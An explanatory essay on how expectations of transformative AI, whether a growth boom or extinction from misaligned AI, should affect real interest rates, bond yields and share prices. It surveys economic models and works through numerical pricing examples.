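# How financial markets price, and investors position for, uncertain dates of transformative AI

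## Transformative AI, its possible dates, and the prices that depend on them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. Investors have to take a position anyway, if only by default, because a thirty-year government bond sold in 2026 makes its last payment in 2056, and much of what a buyer pays for a company's shares is for profits more than ten years away. In the past few years, a small group of economists has worked out how a belief in transformative AI should affect interest rates and share prices, and has searched market data for signs of that belief.

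### What counts as transformative

People who use the term "transformative AI" mean a bigger change than most newcomers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a note for a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Muehlhauser complained that readers kept taking it as a synonym for the "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. AI that changed offices only as much as electricity changed factories would not meet his definition.

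Economists need a more exact definition of transformative AI to price it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) divides it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI, whose goals match human values, raises world output growth above 30% a year. Unaligned AI causes human extinction.

The 30% figure comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years. In the historical series Davidson used, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Growth has therefore risen tenfold before, but 30% is far above any rate on record. Davidson judged growth of 30% plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

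Many outcomes fall between these two cases. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. They call the effects transformative, although the growth rate is half the threshold that Chow and colleagues set. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, define transformative AI even more loosely, as having a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. The definition affects how a result can be interpreted, because bond prices that rule out 30% growth could still be consistent with investors expecting 5%.

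There is also a gap between what AI can do and what the economy does with it. At a 2025 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the organisers asked economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises one reply, by the economist Ben Jones, that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. Bondholders care mostly about when growth takes off, which may therefore be well after AI reaches that level of capability.

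### Why a single date is not enough

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, including some probability that it never does. One influential example is the 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Its median, the figure people usually quote, was 2050. Chow and colleagues point out that Cotra also gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2100, and moved the median to 2040 two years later. Other experts' medians differ by decades.

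The median date alone is of little use for pricing a bond. Two investors might both give 2050 as their median, while the first sees a 25% chance of arrival before 2036 and the second a 2% chance. For the second, a ten-year bond bought in 2026 is a nearly ordinary asset. For the first, there is a one-in-four chance that by the time the bond is repaid, the world will be unrecognisable or will no longer exist. The two would mostly agree about a thirty-year bond, since both think arrival before 2056 is more likely than not. Bonds of different lengths therefore carry information about different periods.

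The average arrival date is misleading in the same way. A lender whose loan to a data-centre builder falls due in 2031 needs to know how likely the revenue is to arrive by then, and the average date hardly helps with that.

### Bonds, inflation and shares

A bond is a promise of fixed payments, and its yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds it to the end. Because the payments are fixed, the return to a new buyer can change only through the price. An *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year bond that costs $1,000 and pays 3% a year. If after one year market rates have risen to 4%, the bond is worth about $925; if they have fallen to 2%, it is worth $1,082. The same change in yield moves the prices of longer bonds more. A single payment of $1,000 due in thirty years costs $552 at a yield of 2% and $231 at 5%. Traders measure changes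 in yield in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point.

Part of an ordinary bond's yield compensates investors for expected inflation. The rest is the real interest rate, so a yield of 4.5% with expected inflation of 2.5% gives a real rate of about 2%. The theory of transformative AI concerns this real rate, which is hard to infer from an ordinary bond's yield because nobody can observe expected inflation directly.

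Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, avoid much of the difficulty. The U.S. Treasury sells them with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years, and their principal, the sum owed to the buyer, rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, according to TreasuryDirect, the Treasury's website for bond buyers. Suppose a $1,000 TIPS pays a fixed 2%. After consumer prices have risen by 3%, the principal is $1,030 and the half-yearly interest is $10.30 instead of $10. Because the buyer locks in a return above inflation, the yield on TIPS is close to a direct measure of the real rate. The measure is imperfect because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, their yields include some compensation for uncertainty about future real rates, and the Treasury never repays less than the original principal. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are plausibly small.

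A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price is harder to interpret. Suppose a company will pay $5 a share next year and 2% more each year after that, and investors require a return of 7% a year (all figures after inflation). The share is worth $5 divided by the difference between 7% and 2%, or $100. About $62 of that comes from payments more than ten years away. If investors learn that AI will raise the growth rate of the payments to 4%, the share's value rises to $167. If the same news also leads them to require a 9% return, the value is still $100.

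Real interest rates also affect that sum. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that these rates affect the price of every asset, because each price is a discounted value of future cash flows.

The equity premium is the return that investors expect from shares above the return on safe bonds. With a safe real rate of 2%, the premium in the example is five percentage points. The safe rate and the premium need not move together. In a model by the economist Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium widens from 6% to over 20%. The model's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

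### What a dollar is worth when everything has changed

All these prices follow from one formula. The price of an asset is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a discount factor:

price = E[M × payoff]

Here E is the average over all possible future states, weighted by their probability, and M, the discount factor, is the weight investors give today to a dollar received in a particular state. Ordinary impatience makes M somewhat less than one. M also varies between states, and this variation is what matters for AI. Investors give a dollar more weight in states where they expect to be poorer, because they would need it more. Andrews and Farboodi note that M could even be zero after human extinction, when nobody is left to spend the money, or in a post-scarcity economy, where people can already consume whatever they like.

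A hypothetical example shows how much these beliefs can affect bond prices. Suppose a bond pays $1 in ten years, and investors value a dollar in an ordinary future at 80 cents today. If they are certain of an ordinary future, the bond costs 80 cents and yields 2.3% a year. Now suppose they come to believe there is a 10% chance they will be ten times richer and a 5% chance of extinction, and that a person ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much.

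| State in ten years | Probability | Value today of $1 in that state | Contribution to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 85% | $0.80 | $0.680 |
| Ten times richer | 10% | $0.08 | $0.008 |
| Extinction | 5% | $0 | $0 |

The price drops to about 69 cents and the yield rises to 3.8%, even though the bond's payment is the same and the ordinary future is still the most likely.

The prospect of AI can also lower bond yields. If the two unusual states are replaced with a 15% chance that AI halves the income of the people who buy bonds, an extra dollar in that state is worth twice as much to them, or $1.60. The same bond then costs 92 cents and yields 0.8%. Much of the theoretical dispute is about which of these tables better describes the people who set bond prices.

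The formula also explains why researchers so often study government bonds, even though a chipmaker's stock is the more obvious AI asset. A safe bond's payoff is fixed, so if its price moves, M must have moved. A share price can move because M changed or because expected profits did, and one cannot tell which from the price alone. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) uses the same equation to examine whether AI shares are in a bubble, comparing market prices with values estimated from cash-flow scenarios and discount rates.

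### How one belief reaches many prices

If many people became convinced that transformative AI was fifteen years away, the most direct effect would be on saving. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so they want fewer bonds, which pushes real interest rates up. People who expect to lose their jobs have more reason to save, which pushes rates down. At a Bank of England lecture in June 2026, Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, compared this precautionary saving with a surge in demand for capital, in which firms that want to build data centres, chips and power plants compete for the same savings and push rates up. Korinek described the two forces as moving the natural rate, r*, in opposite directions. The natural rate is the short-term real interest rate expected once temporary shocks have passed.

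Expectations about transformative AI also affect share prices through expected company profits, but the effect differs between companies. An investor who believes AI will produce large gains still has to judge whether they will go to today's listed companies, their customers, or firms whose shares the public cannot buy.

Asset prices also depend on the risk that claims will not be honoured, since a borrower may be unable or unwilling to repay a bond, and the law may stop protecting shareholders. Transformative AI could make government debt either safer or riskier. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Kung and colleagues in which good news about AI improves the expected public finances, so Treasuries become safer and their yields fall. But governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches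 zero and taxes on labour no longer raise much revenue. A government in that position might be a much less reliable debtor, even if the country were rich.

A bond yield reflects the combined effects of people's plans to save, firms' plans to build, and lenders' opinion of the government, so a ten-basis-point move does not by itself show which of these changed.

### Three questions that get mixed up

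How prices should change if investors expect transformative AI is a theoretical question. The relevant evidence concerns the theory's assumptions: how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, who owns the assets that gain from AI, and whether real rates have risen with expected growth in the past.

Researchers study recorded prices by looking at the level of real yields or by running event studies, which test whether prices move unusually around dates when a certain kind of news arrived. Such work can establish that yields fell, but explaining the fall requires theory. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields declined around major AI model releases. They acknowledge that the declines imply lower expected consumption growth in one class of economic models but can be consistent with higher growth in others.

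A third question is what an investor should hold, and answers to the other two do not settle it. The right holdings depend on how assets pay off if transformative AI arrives early, late or not at all, and on the investor's circumstances, such as a salary that AI might end or debts due before the investments pay off.

People often move from one of these questions to another by relying on the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect available information, which makes it very hard to beat the market using public knowledge. In a post that later became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that short timelines would make real interest rates high. Because thirty- to fifty-year real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it. The argument depends on its first premise. If Maresca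 is right that rates can stay low even when markets expect transformative AI, we can learn little from low rates about timelines or market error.

Even when the market is wrong, an investor may not be able to profit from the error. An investor who correctly bets on extinction will not be alive to collect, and a bet on universal wealth pays out when money has lost most of its use. To profit while money is still useful, the investor needs others to adopt the same view before either outcome arrives, and must stay solvent until they do.

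*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates policies that assume a particular timeline from those that hold up whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it arrives by a quite different technical route. On investment, it focuses less on how individuals hedge their portfolios than on whether investors as a whole stay diversified enough across possible dates.

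## Why expected transformative AI could raise real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 post that expecting transformative AI would raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. The argument is unusual in that expecting a boom and expecting a catastrophe both push rates up.

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* is the June 2026 revision of the paper. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it still makes both claims, with the qualification that greater uncertainty about future consumption could push rates down.

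### The Ramsey rule

The argument rests on a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

In symbols, r = ρ + γg + δ. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

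The rule comes from a household's choice between spending a dollar today and lending it for a year. If it lends, it gets back e^r dollars after inflation (with continuous compounding). Those dollars are worth less to the household than the same number would be today. Impatience multiplies their value by e^−ρ. The household will be alive to spend them only with probability e^−δ. And because its consumption will have grown by a factor of e^g, each extra dollar will matter only e^−γg times as much. The household is content with its plans when spending and lending are equally attractive:

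1 = e^r × e^−ρ × e^−δ × e^−γg

Taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule. At any interest rate below the one the rule gives, households would rather spend than lend, so the rate would have to rise until borrowers could find lenders.

Chow and colleagues write the rule slightly differently. They count the chance of extinction as part of impatience and replace γ with its inverse, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2, equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, 2% annual growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. Even with γ at 0.5, 30% growth would imply 16%. The highest real rate in the data for their post was below 5%.

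These figures assume that everyone knows the growth rate in advance. If growth is uncertain and follows a bell curve, the formula gains another term, −½γ² × the variance of growth. The term is negative because a wider spread of outcomes gives people more reason to save against the bad ones.

### What a 20% chance does to a bond

For example, if γ is 1, impatience is 1% and ordinary growth is 1.5%, the real yield without any prospect of transformative AI is 2.50%. A bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment of $1 in ten years then costs 77.9 cents.

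Now suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year from year five. If it does, they will consume 4.8 times as much in year ten as today, and an extra dollar then will be worth 0.207 times what it is worth to them now. If growth stays ordinary, the extra dollar will be worth 0.861 times as much as now. The probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 0.861 + 0.2 × 0.207, or 0.730. Discounting for ten years of impatience reduces this to 0.661, so the bond costs 66.1 cents and yields 4.15%.

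The effect of extinction is simpler to calculate, because the dollar would then be worth nothing to anyone. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years lowers the bond's original price by a fifth, to 62.3 cents, and raises the yield to 4.73%.

| Bond and expectation | Price today of $1 | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, ordinary growth | 77.9 cents | 2.50% |
| Ten years, 20% chance of 30% growth from year five | 66.1 cents | 4.15% |
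| Ten years, 20% chance of 60% growth from year five | 63.1 cents | 4.60% |
| Ten years, 40% chance of 30% growth from year five | 54.2 cents | 6.12% |
| Ten years, 20% chance of extinction | 62.3 cents | 4.73% |
| Thirty years, ordinary growth | 47.2 cents | 2.50% |
| Thirty years, 20% chance of extinction | 37.8 cents | 3.24% |

The size of the boom affects the yield much less than its probability does. Growth of 60% instead of 30% would make people 22 times richer by year ten instead of about five times, but it raises the yield by only 0.45 percentage points. Doubling the probability of the boom raises it by almost two points. Faster growth adds little because an extra dollar in the boom is already worth close to nothing. A 20% chance of a boom of any size therefore can't push this yield above the 4.73% it reaches in the extinction case.

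A bond yield is therefore a poor guide to which future investors expect. A 4.15% yield could reflect a 20% chance of the boom or a roughly 15% chance of extinction. Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule also gives the wrong yield. In the first boom example, expected growth is 4.35% a year, which would suggest a yield of 5.35%. The correct yield is 1.2 points lower because most of the bond's price comes from the ordinary future, where extra money is more useful.

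A further problem with long bonds is that a 20% chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds only 0.74 percentage points to a thirty-year yield. The bond's price still falls by a fifth, but the yield spreads that loss over thirty years instead of ten. The thirty-year yield also rises by the same amount whether the danger falls in the first decade or the last, since only the total probability matters. A ten-year yield helps distinguish early risk from constant risk, because it would rise by 2.23 points if the whole 20% fell within the first ten years and by 0.74 points if the yearly risk were constant for thirty. Ordinary news can easily obscure a change of 0.74 points. The thirty-year real yield in the US rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

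Their post contains a fuller version of this calculation. For the yearly chance of transformative AI, they used Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed growth of 1.8% until the AI arrived. In 15% of cases it would be misaligned and cause extinction, and in the rest it would raise growth to 30%. The thirty-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. Raising the chance of misalignment from zero to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Timing had a much larger effect, with a 50% chance of arrival within ten years adding 6.5 percentage points to the thirty-year rate and a 50% chance within five years adding 13.

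Chow and colleagues also tried more cautious forecasts. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a 10% chance added 0.5. I think these results show a limit of the whole method, since real yields often move that much for unrelated reasons. The theory makes a clear prediction when investors are confident that transformative AI will arrive soon, but it is much less useful when they only take the possibility seriously.

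### How far the result depends on the model

The Ramsey rule unrealistically treats the whole economy as one household, so Chow and colleagues checked whether the result also holds in other standard models.

In models with incomplete markets, people cannot insure their wages or borrow freely, so they save more as a precaution. This extra saving lowers the real rate at any given growth rate. But in a benchmark case by the economist Iván Werning, a rise in expected growth still raises the rate by as much as it would with complete markets. The benchmark assumes that individual income risks do not change with the state of the economy. Without that assumption the formula is more complicated, but the authors conclude that good news about growth still raises rates. They find the same in overlapping-generations models, where young savers continually replace old ones.

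Expected transformative AI would not raise real interest rates in every case. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that lifts everybody equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before, and rates do not move. The same happens if a stream of new products keeps money useful however rich people become. In both cases the threat of extinction still raises rates. A shock that makes some futures richer and others poorer could lower rates. If nobody looks ahead, rates do not respond, but far-sighted financial markets would be enough to restore the effect even if consumers were short-sighted.

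Expected growth raises real interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who set bond prices. How suddenly AI takes off doesn't matter, as long as consumption is high by the time the bond matures. This applies only to long-term rates. Over a few years, higher rates often go with slower growth, because a central bank that raises rates too far slows the economy.

### A race to own capital

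The argument so far is that rates rise because people save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts a much larger rise in a model where people save vastly more.

The model assumes that when AI takes over a job, the wages go to whoever controls the AI. The total amount of labour stays fixed. On the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and each household receives a share of the AI labour. The share depends on the household's capital relative to the average, raised to a power λ. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share, and the model reduces to that of Chow and colleagues without the extinction risk. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values favour the rich more strongly.

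Before AI arrives, capital thus earns an ordinary return and also entitles its owner to a share of future wages. A bond earns interest but does not count towards that share. Nobody would lend at the ordinary return on capital, since lending would leave them with a smaller share, so the interest rate must include what Maresca calls a strategic premium. The premium is larger when AI is more likely to arrive in the coming year, when λ is higher, and when the wages at stake are worth more.

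Maresca calculated rates for two timelines, one based on Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users:

| Timeline | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

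Without the race, the prospect of AI hardly affects the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. With the race, the one-year rate at least triples. Most of the increase comes from having any race at all, and making the race fiercer adds relatively little.

The households gain nothing by racing. They start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so they end up with equal shares and have given up consumption along the way. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

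There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme, and they all share the timelines of people who follow AI closely. A more basic problem is that households can use their capital to claim AI labour, but not their Treasuries. If they could use both, lending would no longer put them at a disadvantage, and the strategic premium would disappear from the interest rate. The bond rate would then follow the return on capital, which falls in the model as households accumulate savings. It is not clear why a data centre owned on the day transformative AI arrives should count, but not a bond that could have been swapped for one. One possible reason is that everyone would try to make the swap at once, but the model does not include such a rush.

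### Firms competing for savings

The surge in demand for capital that Korinek described could also raise rates, even if households never think about transformative AI. If AI raises the return on new capital from 5% to 8%, many projects that were unprofitable at a borrowing cost of 6% become profitable, and firms will want to borrow to fund them.

Barr (2026) described this channel in a speech as a Federal Reserve governor, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, expecting strong business investment to raise the demand for capital. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, quote Barr as adding that households might save less because they expected higher wages. In the same quotation, Barr reported having already raised a personal estimate of the natural rate "modestly because of higher productivity".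 Christensen and Rudebusch find similar reasoning in work by the economist Lukasz Rachel, where an AI productivity boom increases the demand for capital.

A productivity boom like that of the late 1990s would be enough for either argument, and growth of 30% isn't necessary. This makes the investment channel more plausible than the Ramsey calculation, but also less informative about transformative AI. Expected extinction would not raise rates through the investment channel, because it gives firms no reason to build more.

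The two channels also have different implications for investment. In Maresca's model without the race, households expecting a boom consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down its capital. If firms' demand is the stronger force, investment should rise along with interest rates. Investment and rates together may therefore tell us more about which channel is stronger than rates alone.

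The investment channel can weaken or reverse. Andrews and Farboodi cite the economist Raj Chetty's work on investments that firms cannot undo. A firm that is unsure which chips it will need in three years may wait, so good news about the future can reduce investment today. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, models a different problem in its 2026 annual report. In its model, both a limited productivity boost and transformative AI raise the natural rate. But if automation takes income from the workers who would have bought the products, firms eventually lose their reason to expand, and the natural rate falls below its starting point after the initial rise.

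### Would people really save less before a catastrophe?

Many readers find the extinction half of the argument hard to accept. Few people who worry about AI seem to be borrowing heavily to spend now. Arguably, a sensible person plans for the futures in which humanity survives, since plans are useless in the others.

Ignoring the futures in which nobody survives is sound advice, and the Ramsey rule already does so. But the risk of extinction still weakens the case for saving, because a person can enjoy today's spending for certain, whereas savings pay off only if someone is left to use them. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. At a real rate of zero, borrowing $10 costs this person $5 on average, because half the time nobody repays. The person would be indifferent to borrowing only at a rate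 of 100%. Rates can rise without anyone going into debt, because people with savings can save less.

The evidence on whether people behave this way is indirect. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS therapy became available in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. After researchers in another Malawi study corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, those people invested more in farming and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

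This is decent evidence that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but much weaker evidence about bond yields. A medical diagnosis is more concrete than a forecast about AI, and pension funds and insurers hold many bonds to cover promised payments, whatever their managers think about extinction. On the other hand, someone with a fatal illness may still save for their children, and human extinction would remove that motive.

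The effect on rates also depends on the kind of catastrophe people expect. If they expect a disaster that destroys much of their wealth but leaves them alive, they have good reason to save, and real rates should fall. Chow and colleagues accept this. They found a few papers in which people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but thought the research on such disasters had severe limitations. The prediction that fear of catastrophe raises rates therefore requires investors to fear extinction, and many people who worry about AI fear something less severe.

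### Is economic growth one thing?

The other main objection is that an AI boom could lower interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which appeared on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of the same goods or new kinds of goods. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves what money can buy, a dollar might bring more satisfaction in the future than it does today. People would then want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

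A person who already owns everything they want has little use for another dollar, but would value it much more if AI produced a treatment that added twenty healthy years to their life. In the ten-year bond example, the boom cut the value of an extra dollar to about a fifth of its present level. If new products kept it at half its present level, the yield would rise to about 3.4% instead of 4.15%, and almost half of the effect would disappear.

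However, new products would lower rates only if they reversed, rather than just slowed, the decline in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer. A commenter on the post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* considered this unlikely, arguing that new goods have historically slowed that decline without reversing it, and that most investors who expected AI to make them richer would expect the same again. On this view, one cannot read investors' beliefs about AI directly from interest rates, but low rates are still some evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon. That conclusion seems right for a typical past boom, but nobody has seen growth of 30% a year, and the products that came with it might be unlike any before them.

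AI could also make real interest rates harder to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) points out that AI would lower some prices but not others, and that people wary of AI might not benefit from the cheaper goods for years. Inflation, and therefore real interest rates, would then differ more from person to person. TIPS protect their owners against changes in one official price index, which might reflect few people's cost of living.

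A similar difficulty arises if AI makes a small group very rich, because everyone else may still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on prices, and that growth above 30% could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. The first reply assumes that the people who get rich from AI are also the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds. Maresca's later model, in which rates fall, drops that assumption.

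## Why the same expectation could leave rates flat or lower them

Suppose there is a 20% chance that within ten years AI makes the owners of capital ten times richer and halves what workers can spend. If the two groups spend equal amounts today, total consumption in that future is about five times the present level, much like the boom that raised the ten-year yield to 4.15% in the earlier example. On that example's assumptions (γ of 1, impatience of 1%, ordinary growth of 1.5%), both groups would pay 77.9 cents for a promise of $1 in ten years if there were no prospect of AI. With that prospect, the owners would pay less, as in that example: 64 cents, a real yield of 4.44%. The workers would pay 98.5 cents, a yield of 0.15%, because the dollar might reach them when they badly needed it.

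Workers would therefore outbid owners for every bond on sale. If bonds are scarce enough, the yield ends up close to 0.15%, even though expected growth has risen.

### Workers who cannot buy shares

Maresca's 2026 model relies on a division of this kind, and its safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises to 11%. Workers live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets. When AI takes over most human labour, much of the gain goes to people who own those assets. Workers then "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in a passage from Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Since they can only save in safe assets, they drive the safe rate down. The equity premium can stay above 20% because the people most anxious to save cannot buy equities.

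Bond yields move much less than the safe rate. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, AI lowers yields at every maturity, but the effect is muted even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. One likely reason is that a bond's yield averages over the years before and after AI arrives, and over futures in which it never does. This may make investors' beliefs harder to infer from bond prices than a collapse in yields would, because investors could expect growth of 11% while thirty-year yields looked ordinary.

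Maresca's 2025 paper, in which households race to own capital, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, rates rise steeply before AI arrives, and Maresca calculated that they would then settle at about 35%, with growth of 30%. The main difference is that every household in that model can buy capital, whereas workers in the later one can buy only a bond. Maresca fairly says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", though that range is very wide.

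The weak point of the later model is that owners have a strong reason to borrow, which would undo its result. With the safe interest rate at zero and shares returning over 20%, an owner could sell workers a safe bond and spend the money on more AI capital. If all owners did this, the extra bonds would satisfy the workers' demand and the safe rate would rise. The result therefore holds only if something limits this borrowing, such as lenders' fear that the borrower will fail if AI disappoints. Yet in June 2026 the hyperscalers, the few very large firms that build most AI data centres, were raising vast sums in the bond market. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because of the wave of new bonds.

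The model's result also depends on workers being shut out of the boom's gains. A worker whose pension fund owns shares would get some of those gains, and so would bid less for bonds.

### Owners who save more as they get richer

A boom that enriches the already rich could also lower rates by adding to the supply of savings, if people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Andrews and Farboodi describe that assumption about saving as empirically supported.

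Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model on it. AI capital does work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to the owners of the capital. Owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value being wealthy. If θ is zero, the rate equals impatience however rich they become. If θ is positive, richer owners will accept a lower return.

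Caballero illustrates the model with numbers that are not fitted to data, including a ρ of 7% and a θ of 1. The economy can settle in a state with little AI capital, where the rate is 3.04%, or in one with a third more capital, where it is 2.56%. Output is 11% higher in the richer state. Workers' share of output falls from 67% to 62%, but their wages rise by 3.5% because each of them works with more equipment. These changes are modest, and the model describes a one-off rise in the level of output rather than growth of 30% a year.

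The economy can move from the poorer state to the richer one only after a period of excessive optimism, because at first there is too little wealth for investors who value capital correctly to accept low returns. In the example, investors initially believe that AI capital will earn five percentage points a year more than it does. Share prices rise, firms invest, and competition for funds pushes up the real interest rate. The optimism fades as returns disappoint. If the capital stock has grown by at least 11% by then, the new capital stays and the rate eventually falls to 2.56%. If the optimism fades sooner, share prices crash and the economy gradually returns to its original state and interest rate.

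In this model, rates rise during the boom and fall below their starting point only if the boom succeeds, so it does not quite support the claim that good AI news lowers rates. A long bond covers both periods, so its yield depends on how long the boom lasts. Suppose the boom holds the short-term real rate at 5% for five years, and the rate then drops immediately to 2.56%. The thirty-year yield would be about 2.97%, slightly below the original 3.04%, but the ten-year yield would be 3.78%. If the boom lasted ten years, even the thirty-year yield would rise, to 3.37%.

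Caballero suggests that falling long-term yields around AI model releases are consistent with a lower long-run interest rate. This explanation works if investors think the AI boom is mostly over or will be brief. In Caballero's model, owners' savings finance AI capital and there is no separate market for Treasuries, so the explanation also requires assuming that newly rich owners would put much of their money into safe bonds.

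### A government that collects more tax

Treasury yields could also fall because AI makes the US government more creditworthy, even if people's expectations of their own future consumption don't change. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that Treasury holders already have a large stake in productivity growth.

They start from rules of thumb published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion. Mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion, or about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue. Faster growth has the opposite effect.

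Revenue rises slightly faster than GDP because higher real incomes push households into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less. The cost of Medicare, the health programme for older people, depends largely on how many people turn 65. Congress decides each year what to spend on defence and most government departments. Social Security pensions depend on wages when a person first claims, but afterwards rise only with prices. Over ten years, a 1% rise in GDP therefore adds 0.25% to their cost. By year 30, after most of today's pensioners have died, it adds about 0.81%.

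Kung and colleagues then value the national debt as a claim on future primary surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus all spending except interest. On the CBO's projections, the next thirty years of primary balances are worth minus $12.5 trillion today. The debt has a market value of $32.1 trillion, so investors must be counting on later surpluses worth $44.6 trillion today. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth raises the thirty-year figure by $1.3 trillion, to minus $11.2 trillion. An extra 0.5 points raises it by $6.5 trillion and leaves the debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of the baseline 172%.

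These calculations already assume that real rates rise with growth, eventually one for one. If rates did not rise, the gain from an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would be $2.5 trillion. Under the fiscal argument, faster growth therefore still raises the risk-free interest rate, but the improvement in the government's finances outweighs that increase.

How far yields would fall is less clear. The post gives a figure of about 70 basis points for the $1.3 trillion case and later one of 101, without reconciling them. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's value. That matches a fall of 70 basis points if the average payment on the debt is just under six years away, and of 101 if it is four years away. The larger figure has three parts:

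- 39 basis points come from lower expected inflation.
- 44 come from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.
- 17 come from a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up to own something as safe and easy to sell as a Treasury.

The inflation part would not lower TIPS yields, since these are real rates. If TIPS yields fell as much as ordinary yields, the fall would be hard to explain in this way alone.

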